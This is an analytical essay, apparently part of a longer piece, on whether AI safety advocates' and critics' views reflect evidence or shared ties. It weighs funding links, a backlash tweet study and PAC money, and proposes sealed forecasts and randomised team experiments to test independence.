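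Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organizational support. Justin Wang traces their links to effective altruism through funders and past jobs. Some of these links are real and also connect the nonprofits to the transition plans. Steven Adler, one of Guidelight's leaders, reviewed *AI 2027*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both Encode AI and the AI Futures Project.

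Other links are weaker than they look. The article notes that Page Hedley, Guidelight's other leader, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But Hedley was there in 2024 and 2025, and the fund collapsed in 2022. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks only for help developing the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible, but the article describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down.

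Every open letter requires coordination, so evidence of coordination doesn't show that the organizers planned to exploit the incident. Showing that would require evidence of their intent, such as drafts or messages, which the ties and dates in the article don't provide. Neither Guidelight nor Encode AI seems to have responded publicly to the article by early December. The signatories had published some of their reasons with the letter, and Alexander had answered the related charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger for profit in an essay two weeks before the article.

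The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* count as one source, because they all endorse the same text. The signatories' comments are more useful. Dawn Song cites her own group's tests, in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, writes that in recent years the speed of progress has come as a surprise every few months. Song's comment adds more than Chan's because it points to evidence that other people can check.

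Connor Williams makes nearly the opposite charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), arguing that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. So one critic fears that effective altruists will use their connections to hold AI companies back, while Williams fears that those connections will keep them from doing so. Both could be partly right, since the movement has many members. But if the same ties are consistent with both a plot to slow AI down and an inability to do so, they are not enough to show which is happening.

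#### The backlash

Critics of AI safety have ties too. Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, which Model Republic published a month before the *Stanford Review* article. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another was that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine became much more common right after Coxon's resignation.

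Tyler Johnston found that accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry produced or amplified much of this. They included Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund it. He concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism too, and that some of the busiest critics have no known industry ties.

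Johnston's evidence has the same weakness as the *Stanford Review*'s. A coordinated campaign would produce a sudden rise after a famous resignation, but so would dozens of people reacting separately to the same news. Johnston found the accounts by searching for people promoting these attacks, so the data can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. They do show that a reader shouldn't count nine lines of attack from an overlapping set of accounts as nine separate objections.

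Both sides are well funded. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By October 2026 it had gone a quarter without a new donation, and political groups that favor AI safety had become a major source of funding. Innovation Council Action, which Johnston also names, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

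OpenAI's staff were on both sides, although a table of employers would list them identically. Brockman helped fund the campaign against regulation, while Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Tests that would help

The best evidence would come from recording what people think before they have had a chance to influence each other.

**Views before and after a job move.** Joe Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic is a good baseline, but an imperfect one, because Carlsmith showed it to communications staff at both the old and new employers before publishing. A better baseline would be dated forecasts that someone sealed before applying for the job.

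The test also needs a comparison group, because news changes everyone's forecasts. Suppose a researcher expects automated AI research in 2033 before moving to an AI company, and in 2029 a year later. If similar researchers who didn't move changed their forecasts from 2034 to 2031 over the same year, the news probably accounts for three of the mover's four years, and the new job for at most about one. Even that year could have another explanation if people who are already changing their minds are more likely to move. Comparing people who accepted an offer with people who turned one down would reduce this problem but not remove it.

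Authors could make blind forecasts by privately answering the same list of questions before reading each other's drafts, then answering again afterward. Similar answers in the first round would suggest common evidence or a common background, and changes between rounds would show how much the drafts influenced them. Herd and cousin_it came close to doing this, but they published only their final statements, so readers can't see how much the two had disagreed before.

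Teams could do the same within a single plan. Larsen says many members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about secret AI projects while they were writing Plan A, but the plan presents one best guess. If each member's first estimate were public, readers could tell whether those estimates were close together or far apart.

Larsen has asked other people to write detailed scenarios for rival proposals, including arms control for AI chips and a single international project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This would help, but he also asks anyone making a serious attempt to get in touch. Contact may well improve the scenarios, but the new authors would start out with a tie to the old ones, which is bad for testing independence.

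A funder who wanted the test could instead commission plans from people who have never worked in AI safety, such as arms inspectors, insurers or central bankers, and ask them not to contact existing authors. Background reading can pass on assumptions as easily as a colleague can, so the funder could assign it at random. Half the teams would read *AI 2027* first, and half would get only raw data on AI progress. Homophily couldn't then explain a difference between the two halves.

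Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If the teams' dates for automated AI research typically varied by six years, an experiment with 20 teams could reliably detect an influence only if it shifted the average date by more than about five years. With 80 teams, it could detect a shift of about two and a half years. Questions whose answers vary less, such as how many chips inspectors would miss, might need fewer teams.
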